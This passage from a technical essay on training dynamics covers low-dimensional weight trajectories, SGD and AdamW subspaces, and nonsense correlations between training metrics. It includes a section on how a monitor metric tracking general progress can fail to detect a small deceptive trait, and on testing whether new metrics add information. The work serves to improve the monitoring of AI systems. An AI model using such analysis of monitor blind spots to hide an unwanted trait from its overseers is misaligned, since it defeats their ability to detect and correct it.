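After ten steps the model has learned the strongest pattern but very little of the weakest, so its path is almost a straight line. With more steps it also learns the weaker patterns, and the participation ratio rises. The ratio levels off at about 2.1 instead of 3, however long training continues, because all three residuals shrink together early on and this shared decline appears in PCA as movement along one direction. Metrics that respond to different patterns would agree for the same reason.

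Real data often have such eigenvalues. Mao and colleagues found that eigenvalues fall steeply, over a very large range, in the pixels of photographs, a language model's representations of text, and sound recordings. They call such data "sloppy" and model the decline as $\lambda_i = e^{-c(i-1)}$, where a larger $c$ means a steeper fall. They then count the dimensions that hold 95% of the variance across many runs, each started from different random weights. This count includes differences between runs as well as movement within each run.

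The number of dimensions depends on $c$, on the number of steps, and on the scale of the true weights relative to the initial ones. The targets are the same in every run and produce a few strong dimensions, while the random initial weights differ between runs and add a long tail of weak ones. When the true weights were at least about nine times the scale of the initial weights, a broad range of settings gave fewer than three dimensions. More steps usually add dimensions, as in the example, but when the initial weights are small and the eigenvalues decline slowly, long training reduces the number because all the runs end up fitting the data very well.

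This gives a reason to expect a few strong directions in larger models too, since text has the right kind of eigenvalues. It also suggests that longer runs will have more weak directions. But the proofs cover only linear models and kernel methods, which replace the products $x_i\cdot x_j$ with another fixed measure of similarity. The proofs are also about predictions rather than weights, and Mao and colleagues note that linear and deep networks differ vastly in weight space.

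Modular addition doesn't fit this explanation well. Suppose a linear model receives each number as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that number's position. For the full set of questions modulo 53, $K$ has one largest eigenvalue, then 104 equal ones half as large, and the rest are zero. The eigenvalues don't decline gradually, so they don't put the patterns in order. A deep network builds its own features, whose eigenvalues may well decline, but the raw data alone cannot explain why grokking runs concentrate. Toy models and language models may therefore have low-dimensional paths for different reasons. If so, finding such paths in one is weak evidence about the other.

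### Steep directions of the loss

The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along them. A classifier with $k$ classes typically has about $k$ eigenvalues far larger than the rest. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) showed that this number comes from the task. When they relabeled handwritten digits as odd or even, only two large eigenvalues remained.

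Gur-Ari and colleagues also found that, early in training, the gradient moves into the space spanned by these $k$ steep directions, until nearly all of its squared length lies there. After roughly the first hundred steps this space changed little, while the space of the next $k$ directions kept changing. If ten directions contain nearly the whole gradient, a small gradient step restricted to those ten should lower the loss almost as much as the unrestricted step. The researchers therefore suggested that learning may happen mostly in this tiny subspace, but they left the direct test to later work.

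Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran that test on three small networks, which classified digits, photographs and sentences. They trained each network with SGD until the steep directions held more than 95% of the gradient's length. They then trained one copy using only the part of each update inside the steep subspace, and another using only the part outside it. The copy restricted to steep directions stopped learning, and its loss slowly rose. The other copy learned as well as with ordinary SGD, despite losing most of every update. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the photographs and 69% for the sentences.

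A valley with two weights shows how this can happen. Song and colleagues use the loss

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\left(1000x^2 + y^2\right)$$

which is steep in $x$ and nearly flat in $y$. At $x = 0.01$, $y = 0.5$ the gradient is $(10,\ 0.5)$, so the steep part accounts for 99.9% of its length. Yet $x$ contributes only 0.05 to a loss of 0.175, and $y$ contributes the rest.

To imitate random batches, they randomly add $100xy$ to the loss or subtract it at every step. At these values of $x$ and $y$, the extra term shifts the gradient in $x$ by 50 in either direction. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a step in $x$ alone moves $x$ to either 0.004 or 0.014, and the average loss from $x$ rises from 0.050 to 0.053. A step in $y$ alone lowers the expected loss by only about 0.000025, but these small gains add up over many steps, while the steep gradient in $x$ mostly corrects for the previous step's random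 shift.

When Song and colleagues removed the noise by computing each gradient on the whole training set, the alignment with the steep directions vanished almost at once, although gradient descent followed nearly the same path with and without noise. The same explanation accounts for this result. When the learning rate was so large that the weights bounced from one side of the valley to the other, the alignment returned even without noise, but training within the steep subspace still failed.

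Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out the conditions for quadratic losses in general. For a single direction with curvature $\lambda$, at distance $c$ from the minimum and with gradient noise of variance $\kappa^2$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the expected loss only if

$$\eta < \frac{2\lambda c^2}{\lambda^2c^2 + \kappa^2}$$

In the valley above, the learning rate limit is about 0.00008 for $x$ and 0.4 for $y$. A learning rate of 0.0001 is slightly too large for the steep direction and thousands of times smaller than the limit for the flat one. Deng and colleagues also proved that if the learning rate is constant and training starts far enough from the minimum, alignment first falls and then settles at a level that approaches 1 as the gap between steep and flat curvature grows. Their proofs assume constant curvature, which real networks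 don't have.

Later experiments agree with Song's result. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the steep and flat parts of each update separately, and only changes to the flat part markedly affected training speed. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the steep part from the first step onward. The networks often matched or beat SGD in accuracy, but at larger learning rates many runs diverged early, so steps in the steep directions seem to help keep training stable. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same split when several workers trained copies of a network separately and periodically averaged them.

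Training can still work without using every direction. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose directions by how strongly a small change in the initial weights affects the final weights. Training worked when restricted to about 300 directions along which such changes shrink, or to about 1,000 along which they grow, but it needed about 4,000 of the directions along which they stay almost the same.

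AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, instead ranked the Hessian's eigenvectors by how much of the current gradient lies along each one, and kept just enough to capture nearly all of the gradient. Training in only these directions, with a search for a good step length at every step, matched full training on several physics equations. The selected eigenvectors change during training, so a small set at each step can still add up to many directions over a whole run.

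The curvature results also explain why steep directions can dominate the gradient but contribute little to PCA on checkpoints. Weights bounce back and forth along these directions without getting far. This bouncing can also distort metrics built on the gradient. In the valley, moving $x$ from 0.01 to 0 cuts the gradient's length from 10 to 0.5 but leaves the remaining loss along $y$ unchanged. A fall in gradient length may therefore reflect less bouncing due to a larger batch or a smaller learning rate, without any change in what the model has learned.

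### What the optimizer contributes

In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) attributes the dominant direction to AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Xu trained a transformer with 51 million weights on simple children's stories for 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 200. About one sequence in ten was a probe, in which the model had to recall a value paired with a codeword.

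AdamW changes each weight $\theta$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \mu\theta$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $\mu$ sets the weight decay. A weight with a small gradient that keeps the same sign takes steps almost as large as one with a big gradient. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves. Over thousands of steps, small consistent pushes can therefore build up into a long movement.

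Measurements by Song and colleagues support part of this account. For a small transformer, they computed each optimizer's effective learning rate in steep and in flat directions. For plain gradient descent, it was 0.01 in both. For Adam with momentum, it was almost zero in steep directions and about 2.7 in flat ones, although the nominal learning rate was 0.001.

In Xu's main runs, one direction held about 79% of the squared displacement from the start. The analysis does not centre the data, and a random walk measured in the same way gives 81%. When Xu rescaled every displacement to length 1, the share fell to between 71% and 72%, compared with $4/j^2 \approx 69\%$ for a long random walk, where $j \approx 2.405$ is the first zero of the Bessel function $J_0$. Random walks give similar shares, so neither result shows that AdamW produces an unusually concentrated path.

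Xu also argues that the total update over 200 steps lines up with the dominant direction much better than the gradient from a single batch does. Early in training, the cosine between the update and this direction was 0.15 to 0.32. But the dominant direction is computed from these same updates, which accounts for much of the alignment. If a run consisted of 50 equally long updates at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosines with that direction would add up to 1, and a typical cosine would be 0.14.

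Other features differ from a random walk. The updates reversed direction along the dominant axis around step 5,000. The dominant directions of the early and late parts of the run had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.32, whereas independent random steps would give almost exactly 0.

To test the role of AdamW's rescaling, Xu varied $\beta_2$, which controls how far back the average $v$ reaches. When $\beta_2$ is zero, AdamW uses only the latest squared gradient. These runs lasted 4,000 steps.

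| $\beta_2$ | First component, displacements rescaled | First component, raw | Size of displacement | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68.8% | 83.1% | 120 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 68.3% | 82.5% | 123 | 94% |
| 0.90 | 66.7% | 80.8% | 128 | 81% |
| 0.80 | 63.8% | 79.0% | 141 | 68% |
| 0 | 52.5% | 81.3% | 160,000 | 0.5% |

Changing $\beta_2$ clearly affects the path, and the rescaled share falls steadily, though the raw share hardly moves. The largest drop in the rescaled share comes from a run in which the weights exploded and the model never learned the probe task, so it is weak evidence about successful training. Between $\beta_2 = 0.99$ and $0.80$, the rescaled share changes by only five percentage points.

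The comparison with SGD is harder to interpret. The SGD paths were nearly collinear. Between steps 600 and 2,000, the first component accounted for 100% of the variation under SGD, with or without momentum, against 61.5% under AdamW. Xu concludes that replacing AdamW with SGD eliminates the structure, but the change removed movement in other directions rather than spreading the paths over more of them.

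The SGD models also learned very little. After 4,000 steps their validation losses were 8.12 without momentum and 5.10 with it, while AdamW reached 1.59. Weight decay alone can explain their straight paths, because shrinking every weight by the same factor moves the model in a straight line towards zero. If the weights started at the usual scale for this type of model (a standard deviation of 0.02), decay alone would have moved them about 40 units without momentum and 55 with it, close to the 40.2 and 54.2 that Xu measured.

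Xu tried to allow for the difference in progress by comparing the optimizers at similar losses. But AdamW passed through the relevant range before its second checkpoint, so the comparison uses windows of three to five checkpoints, too few to show many directions. It is not yet known whether SGD would follow a similar path to AdamW if both trained the model well. Frontier developers could get a different trajectory even with the same optimizer, because weight decay and the learning-rate schedule also affect it.

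### What the minor directions carry

Small components strongly affected what both Xu's grokking networks and this transformer could do. The transformer's validation loss on stories fell steadily while its accuracy on the probe rose and fell repeatedly, between 40% and 78% with one random seed and between 20% and 67% with the other. The size of the residual, meaning all displacement outside the dominant direction, fluctuated with accuracy, but the position along the dominant direction did not, so a monitor based on that position would have missed the swings.

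Xu also measured the change in weights between a peak of probe accuracy and a neighboring trough. Only about 4 to 10% of its squared length lay along the dominant direction. The weight changes in different swings pointed in almost unrelated directions and together spanned at least ten dimensions. Keeping the next five components would have captured 60 to 67% of the remaining change with one seed, but only 15 to 22% with the other.

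The size of the residual would have been a poor monitor as well. Its correlation with probe accuracy was +0.85 in one seed and +0.76 in the other over the first 4,000 steps, but −0.73 and −0.79 after step 6,000. Someone who calibrated an alarm on the early steps would have misinterpreted the later ones, when a larger residual tended to accompany lower probe accuracy.

These correlations come from one small model, two seeds and an artificial task, and each was computed from only about 20 successive checkpoints. Xu also doubled the probe's weight in the loss at step 4,000, so the reversal may depend on that change. Even so, two metrics went from strong agreement to strong disagreement within a single run.

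By the end of training, the model's probe accuracy had fallen to about 16%. Xu then resumed training with a fresh optimizer and tried several learning rates. With the best one, accuracy rose to 78% within 1,000 steps, while the model's position along the dominant direction stayed largely unchanged. Accuracy fell back to 28% by step 2,000. With the other seed, it recovered to a peak of only 36 to 42%.

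## How much agreement to expect from unrelated metrics

A correlation of 0.9 between two metrics is evidence that they measure related things only if two arbitrary metrics of the same run would usually correlate less strongly. The run's effective dimension gives a rough estimate of that baseline.

### From directions to correlations

Suppose that $k$ coordinates, $z_1$ to $z_k$, fix a model's position on its trajectory through weight space. Any metric computed from the weights alone is then a function of those $k$ numbers. If $k = 1$, a metric that always rises or always falls with $z_1$ puts the checkpoints in the same order as $z_1$ or in exactly the reverse order. Any two such metrics therefore have a rank correlation of 1 or −1, even if they were designed to measure different things.

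With more coordinates, the correlation depends on which directions each metric responds to. The simplest case is a pair of linear metrics,

$$A = a_1z_1 + \dots + a_kz_k, \qquad B = b_1z_1 + \dots + b_kz_k$$

where the coordinates are principal components, so they are uncorrelated across checkpoints. If every coordinate has variance 1, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

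which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of coefficients. Now pick the direction of $b$ at random, scale $b$ to length 1, and measure it along $k$ perpendicular axes, the first of which points along $a$. The $k$ squared lengths add up to 1. No axis is special, so each averages $1/k$, and the first of them is $r^2$. The expected squared correlation is therefore exactly $1/k$.

| Equal directions | Expected $r^2$ | Typical size of $r$ (root mean square) | Chance that $r$ is beyond ±0.9 |
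|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.02% |

On a run with three equal directions, one random pair of metrics in ten correlates beyond ±0.9. With ten equal directions, only about one pair in 6,000 does. How surprising a correlation is therefore depends on how many directions the run has.

The usual textbook error bar is a special case of this rule. Centring $n$ independent observations leaves $n-1$ directions, so the expected squared correlation between two unrelated lists is $1/(n-1)$. Using this formula for a training run assumes that every checkpoint adds a new direction. For 200 checkpoints it gives a typical chance correlation of 0.07, but if the run has only three equal directions, the correct value is 0.58.

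Real trajectories have unequal directions. Let direction $i$ have variance $\lambda_i$, and draw all the coefficients independently from a standard normal distribution. The average squared covariance of the two metrics is then $\sum\lambda_i^2$, and the square of their average variance is $(\sum\lambda_i)^2$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$E[r^2] \approx \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}$$

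where PR is the participation ratio. This is only approximate, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages.

An exact version exists. Let $p_i$ be the share of a random metric's own variance that comes from direction $i$, averaged over all such metrics. The random signs of the coefficients cancel every cross term, which leaves $E[r^2] = \sum p_i^2$. These shares are more even than those of the trajectory, because a metric with a small coefficient on the dominant direction gets most of its variance from the others. For two directions,

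$$p_1 = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1}+\sqrt{\lambda_2}}$$

If the trajectory's shares are 95% and 5%, a random metric's average shares are 81% and 19%. The expected squared correlation is then 0.70, whereas the approximation from the participation ratio gives 0.90. For random metrics like these, the approximation is never too low, but it can be much too high when one or two directions dominate.

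Developers track metrics such as loss and accuracy because they respond to learning, so these metrics are probably partly aligned with whichever direction learning mostly follows. They should therefore agree more than the rule predicts for random metrics, even if none adds information beyond the others.

### Nonsense correlations

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. If the 46 yearly observations were independent, that correlation would be more than six times its standard error, and the odds against it arising by chance would be many millions to one. Yule called it "simply sheer nonsense", though he imagined an enthusiast crediting both declines to the progress of science. He expected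 the correlation to disappear over a much longer record. He also rejected the common explanation that time was the shared cause, because he did not think time in itself caused anything.

To find out how such correlations arise, Yule drew numbered cards from a well-shuffled pack and correlated samples of ten draws. The 600 correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, as theory predicts. He then correlated running totals of random draws, which are random walks, and the standard deviation rose to 0.51. A third kind of series was smoother still, because successive changes also resembled each other. About 58% of those correlations were beyond ±0.8, and more than a third beyond ±0.9, although the series were unrelated.

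Yule made his smooth series by summing each run of eleven neighboring random numbers and then taking running totals of the sums. Reversing these two steps gives the same series, up to a constant, so each one was a random walk smoothed with a moving sum. Many people smooth training curves this way before comparing them, so Yule's method should worry anyone who reads training plots. His case is extreme, though, because his samples were shorter than the eleven-point window.

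*Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!* (Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, 2017) showed that the expected squared correlation between two long, independent random walks is 0.2405. The typical size of the correlation is therefore 0.49, about the same as for two lists of five random numbers. In a simulation with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. Longer walks do not weaken the correlation, because a random walk stretched in time and rescaled is statistically the same as before.

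We can also use this result to check the participation-ratio rule. A linear metric with random coefficients, computed along a high-dimensional random walk, is a one-dimensional random walk, and two such metrics are nearly independent. The trajectory's participation ratio is 2.5, so the rule gives an expected squared correlation of 0.40, but the exact value is 0.24. Both numbers describe the same situation, because the eigenvalues in the calculation by Ernst and colleagues are in the same proportions as the variance shares from PCA on a random walk. Most of the gap arises because the first component holds 61% of the trajectory's variance but, on average, only about 44% of a random metric's.

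Rank correlations are no safer than Pearson correlations. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, found a typical size of 0.47 for Spearman's coefficient and 0.33 for Kendall's, which is based on how often two series put a pair of time points in the same order. Among independent walks of 2,000 steps, 40% of Pearson, 37% of Spearman and 14% of Kendall correlations were beyond ±0.5. Kendall's percentage is lower mostly because its scale is different. With either rank coefficient, about 94% of unrelated pairs were significant in standard tests at the 5% level. Reducing that to 5% required raising the threshold to about 0.81 for Spearman and 0.60 for Kendall.

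Distance correlation, a more flexible measure of dependence, has the same problem. It compares all the pairwise distances within one series with those within the other, and for independent observations it tends to zero only if the two quantities are unrelated. Yet Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, found that it averaged 0.50 for independent walks of 5,000 steps, compared with 0.03 for the individual steps. In any random walk, points far apart in time tend to be far apart in value, so the two sets of distances look similar even when the walks are unrelated.

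### A shared trend is different from a low dimension

A shared trend and a low effective dimension each make metrics agree. Training runs often have both, but either can occur alone. Marriages and deaths shared a trend without being measurements of the same underlying system. If weights bounce back and forth along a single line around a fixed point, they have no trend, but any two linear metrics that respond to the movement correlate at exactly 1 or −1.

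In the bouncing example, a longer record only confirms the correlation. But when two independent series are each pulled back towards a fixed level, the chance correlation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the observation time, as Ernst, Rogers and Zhou proved in *Yule's "nonsense correlation"*. Douissi, Ernst and Viens (2025) showed in *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* that if the two series are related, the measured correlation settles at the true value. Correlations from a plateau, where metrics fluctuate around stable values, are therefore easier to trust than those measured while everything still drifts.

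When unrelated metrics drift, more data can make them look more related. Suppose two metrics each take a random step plus a steady upward push one tenth as large, and the random steps are independent. Their correlation is about 0.83 after 1,000 steps and 0.98 after 10,000. Repeating the run with new random seeds would reveal a correlation that arose purely by chance, since two driftless walks are negatively correlated as often as positively. Drift has the same sign in every run, so new seeds would not reveal its effect. Remedies such as detrending are meant to remove that effect.

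The apparent dimension also depends on the length of the stretch studied. Yule illustrated this with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Over a full cycle they are uncorrelated, and plotting one against the other gives a circle, which varies equally in two directions. Over a tenth of a cycle both curves are nearly straight, so their correlation is usually close to 1 or −1. In another example, the correlation over the full cycle was 0.5. Among samples covering a fifth of a cycle, nearly half had correlations above 0.9, but about one in eight had a correlation below −0.8. Reversals like the one in Xu's small transformer can therefore occur even if the underlying relation between two metrics never changes.

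### What ten agreeing metrics amount to

Suppose a dashboard shows $n$ metrics, and every pair has the same correlation $r$. After rescaling each metric to variance 1, their table of correlations has one eigenvalue of $1+(n-1)r$ and $n-1$ eigenvalues of $1-r$. Putting these into the participation ratio gives an effective number of metrics,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r^2}$$

Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, used this formula for neurons recorded together in the taste cortex of rats. Ten metrics amount to about 1.2 independent metrics if every pair has a correlation of 0.9, and to 3.1 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

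The formula also has a ceiling of $1/r^2$. At a correlation of 0.9, adding more metrics of the same kind cannot raise the count above 1.23. Adding metrics from a different family helps more. Mazzucato and colleagues showed that with $Q$ clusters, correlated internally but not with each other, the ceiling rises to $Q/r^2$. Ten metrics in two groups of five, with an internal correlation of 0.9, give a count of about 2.4.

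When the correlations differ from pair to pair, the average squared correlation takes the place of $r^2$, which follows from a general formula in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*. It is important to square before averaging, because strong positive and negative correlations would otherwise cancel. For random linear metrics on $k$ equal directions that average is $1/k$, so the effective number becomes

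$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(n-1)/k}$$

and approaches $k$ as $n$ grows. Ten such metrics on a run with three directions amount to about 2.5, and a thousand amount to almost exactly 3.

The effective number measures how widely the metrics spread, so it can understate the value of a single unusual one. Adding one uncorrelated metric to the ten that correlate at 0.9 raises the effective number only from 1.2 to 1.4, even though the new metric may be the only one that responds to something new. Averaging metrics to reduce noise requires a different formula, $n/(1+(n-1)r)$, which gives 1.1 for the original ten. Neither number measures how often several alarms would miss the same event, because that depends on how the metrics behave in rare cases.

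### Curved metrics and noisy ones

The step number alone determines the model's position on any one run, so $k = 1$ is always available. Metrics can still disagree because many of them change direction during the run. For example, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived cosine waves for the components of random walks. Time completely determines the first two components, yet their correlation is zero.

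The link between dimension and agreement therefore holds only if metrics respond to the coordinates in a simple way. If a coordinate $z$ moves evenly from −1 to 1, then $z$ and $z^2$ are uncorrelated, although $z$ determines $z^2$. A metric that measures distance from a checkpoint halfway through the run could behave like $z^2$, falling and then rising. A long run has more opportunities for such reversals than a short one, even when PCA finds few important directions.

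Xie and Zhu constructed two random walks in which the first fully determines the second. Whenever the first walk takes a step $Z$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, the second takes a step of $(Z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. But in the limit of long walks, their rank correlations have the same distribution as those of independent walks, so a test based on them detects the dependence no more often than it gives false alarms on independent walks. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that two metrics carry separate information.

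Measurement noise also lowers agreement. A test score from a small sample of questions varies by chance, and so does an LLC estimate from a short random walk around the checkpoint. If two metrics measure the same coordinate and differ only by independent noise that makes up 20% of each one's variance, their correlation is 0.8 instead of 1. Ten such metrics have an effective number of 1.5 instead of 1, entirely because of measurement error. A low correlation is therefore worth investigating only after someone has estimated how repeatable each metric is on a single checkpoint.

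### A trait that holds 5% of the variance

For safety, the awkward case is a run in which most of the movement is ordinary progress and the dangerous part is small. Suppose that one direction, $P$, reflects general progress and holds 95% of the variance. A second direction, $Q$, reflects an unwanted trait, such as a growing tendency to deceive, and holds the other 5%. The two are uncorrelated over the run. A monitor uses the metric $M = P + Q$, which has total variance 1. Then

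$$\mathrm{corr}(M,P) = \sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.97, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(M,Q) = \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$$

This metric accounts for only 5% of the variation in the trait, even though it looks excellent when plotted against progress. If the alarm goes off when $M$ moves two standard deviations from its average, the trait alone would have to move almost nine of its own standard deviations to trigger it.

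A second metric, $M' = P - Q$, falls when the trait grows. Its correlation with $M$ is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$, so two metrics can agree this closely while responding to the trait in opposite ways. Someone who took $M'$ as confirmation of $M$ would be wrong about the trait, which is what the monitor is meant to track. Taking the difference between them, $M - M' = 2Q$, cancels progress and leaves only the trait. A dashboard with five copies of each metric would have an effective number of only 1.1, so someone could easily dismiss the disagreement as a detail.

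The trait is hard to detect here because $M$ gives both directions the same coefficient. If a metric instead responds about 4.4 times as strongly to $Q$, the small direction, as to $P$, each direction contributes half of the metric's variance, and its correlation with the trait rises to 0.71. At ten times, the correlation is 0.92. The trajectory is the same in each case, so its first principal component still explains 95% of the variance.

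Some ordinary metrics are already sensitive to small components that would barely affect a random linear metric. In Xu's grokking networks, for example, task accuracy depended strongly on such components. To build a metric this sensitive to an unwanted trait, a researcher needs a way to tell which changes in the model belong to the trait, such as a test that elicits it or a second run trained without it.

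## Testing whether a metric adds anything in a small model

Unrelated metrics can agree closely, so a plot of a new metric following test loss is weak evidence that anyone needs the new metric. Toy models allow much stronger tests, because a researcher can train the same model hundreds of times and change a single setting between runs. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least time and compute, since a metric that fails them may not be worth testing further.

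### Comparison with cheap rivals

The cheapest test is to see whether a simpler number does the same job. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, did this for a metric with an elegant theory behind it. The metric estimates a dimension from the log of a single number, such as the loss. They treat 20 successive values as the coordinates of one point, slide along the log to get hundreds of points, and measure how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance $r$:

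$$N(r) \propto r^{d}$$

Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbors on a curve, so $d = 1$, and quadruples it on a surface, so $d = 2$. A theorem by Floris Takens gives conditions under which such points reproduce the shape of a whole system's motion, even though the log records only one quantity. A low estimate of $d$ could therefore show that the training dynamics have become simpler while the loss curve still looks ordinary.

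Karlov and Kravatskiy used low values to warn of loss spikes, sudden rises by a factor of at least ten, in a small transformer learning addition modulo 97. They chose the alarm threshold on 16 runs, under a limit on false alarms, and tested it on 16 new ones. A warning counted if it came within the 500 updates before a spike. They tuned the cheap rivals in the same way, which matters because a carefully tuned metric will often beat an untuned one. One rival was the roughness of the log loss $x_t$,

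$$\text{roughness} = \frac{\text{SD}(x_t - x_{t-1})}{\text{SD}(x_t)}$$

where SD is the standard deviation over a recent window. For a series with a stable average and spread, this equals $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between successive values, so roughness contains no more theory than that correlation does.

| Warning rule | Spikes foreseen | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
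|---|---|---|
| Lowest recent loss | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Roughness of the log loss | 23 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Dimension estimate from the log loss | 22 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Lowest recent gradient norm | 22 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Lowest recent weight norm | 14 of 23 | 3.40 |
| Largest attention score | 4 of 23 | 1.70 |

One missed spike in 23 doesn't show that the dimension estimate is worse than roughness, but these runs give no reason to prefer it. But someone who had compared it only with the weight norm would have concluded that it was very useful. None of these rules is precise. The test runs had 8,000 updates each, so a rate of 2.44 allows up to 31 false alarms alongside the 23 real spikes.

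On another task, the dimension estimate did better than roughness. Karlov and Kravatskiy trained 29 versions of an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use, and tried to pick the best one from the training logs alone. The encoder with the highest dimension estimate was on average 0.41 percentage points less accurate than the best one. Encoders chosen by roughness were 1.20 points below the best, and a random choice would have been 5.47 points below. The estimate also ranked the encoders somewhat better than roughness did, but the margin of error on that difference included zero.

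A metric can predict an outcome less well than every other metric and still improve the prediction when combined with them. To check this, a researcher predicts the outcome from the metrics that are easy to compute, then adds the new metric and measures how much the fit improves. Chryseis Liu (2026), in *Seeking an "Effective Loss" for Grokking in Modular Addition*, a blog post about a single grokking run, did this for a score built from the network's known mechanism. Networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as waves, and the score measures how well each neuron's input and output waves line up. Over 251 checkpoints, the score had a correlation of 0.85 with test accuracy, compared with 0.94 for the weight norm.

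The weight norm and two simple summaries of wave size together explained 93.5% of the variance in test accuracy. Adding a version of the alignment score that does not depend on the size of the weights raised this to 94.2%. The share of the remaining variance that the new score explains is

$$\frac{0.9419 - 0.9348}{1 - 0.9348} \approx 0.11$$

This is the square of a partial correlation of about −0.33. The score therefore added a little, but with the wrong sign, since better alignment went with slightly lower accuracy than the easily computed metrics predicted. Liu concludes that the score is a useful observable but not yet a clean explanatory variable, which seems right for one run.

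### Removing the shared trend

The step number costs even less than the weight norm, and it agrees with every metric that drifts. To find out whether two metrics $x$ and $y$ agree beyond a steady drift, a researcher can fit a straight line in time to each one and correlate the residuals. The result is their partial correlation given the time $t$:

$$r_{xy\cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}}$$

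Suppose both metrics have a correlation of 0.95 with the step number and 0.90 with each other. The formula gives −0.03, so the drift accounts for practically all of their agreement. If their correlation with each other were 0.97, the formula would give about 0.69.

Subtracting a straight line often removes too little of the trend. For example, if $t^2$ and $t^3$ are sampled at many evenly spaced steps from zero and the best straight line is subtracted from each, the residuals still have a correlation of 0.99, because both curves bend upwards. Subtracting a quadratic curve solves that problem, but a flexible enough curve can also remove the event of interest. In a grokking run, most of the change in test accuracy happens in a late rise, and subtracting a curve that follows this rise closely leaves only noise to correlate. Reporting results from several kinds of detrending is therefore safer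 than picking one.

The other standard remedy is differencing, or correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next. A steady drift becomes a constant, which has no effect on a correlation. Two independent random walks become two lists of independent steps, so the textbook error bar is valid again.

Unfortunately, differencing also magnifies measurement noise. Take again two metrics of the same underlying quantity that correlate at only 0.8, because noise makes up 20% of each one's variance. Each difference contains the noise from two checkpoints, with a combined variance of 0.4. If the underlying quantity changes between checkpoints with a variance of 0.1, the correlation of the changes is only

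$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.4} = 0.2$$

Over longer intervals, in which the underlying changes have a variance of 0.6, the correlation rises to 0.6. Differencing over very short intervals can therefore make a real relationship look spurious. Comparing only simultaneous changes can also miss a metric that moves early. Liu's raw score peaked 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) before test accuracy passed 95%. Such a lead would be useful for monitoring, but it lowers the correlation between simultaneous changes, so a researcher should also compare changes at different lags.

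Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, applied both remedies to 90 fine-tuning runs, five for each pairing of three existing language models with six language tasks. Their target was the gap between training and validation accuracy. To compute their metric, they took the gradient of the loss separately for each of 128 fixed training examples and measured how much the examples differed in which weights they affected most. They correlated the metric with the gap within each run and averaged the correlations over runs.

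| Quantities correlated | Mean correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.84 | 90 of 90 |
| Residuals from a linear trend | 0.77 | 89 of 90 |
| Residuals from a quadratic trend | 0.47 | 82 of 90 |
| Residuals from a logarithmic trend | 0.44 | 79 of 90 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.59 | 85 of 90 |

A large part of the agreement comes from the shared shape of the two curves, and the linear correction removes little of it. A correlation of 0.84 corresponds to about 70% of the variance in common, while 0.44 corresponds to 19%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the most modern of the three models, the correlation was only 0.31 after removing a logarithmic trend. The remaining correlation is still positive in most runs, so the metric seems to follow local changes in the gap. However, it has not yet been shown to outperform training accuracy, an obvious and easily computed baseline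 that the paper's main comparisons leave out. Training accuracy is one of the two numbers that define the gap, and once validation accuracy levels off, the gap changes mostly because training accuracy does.

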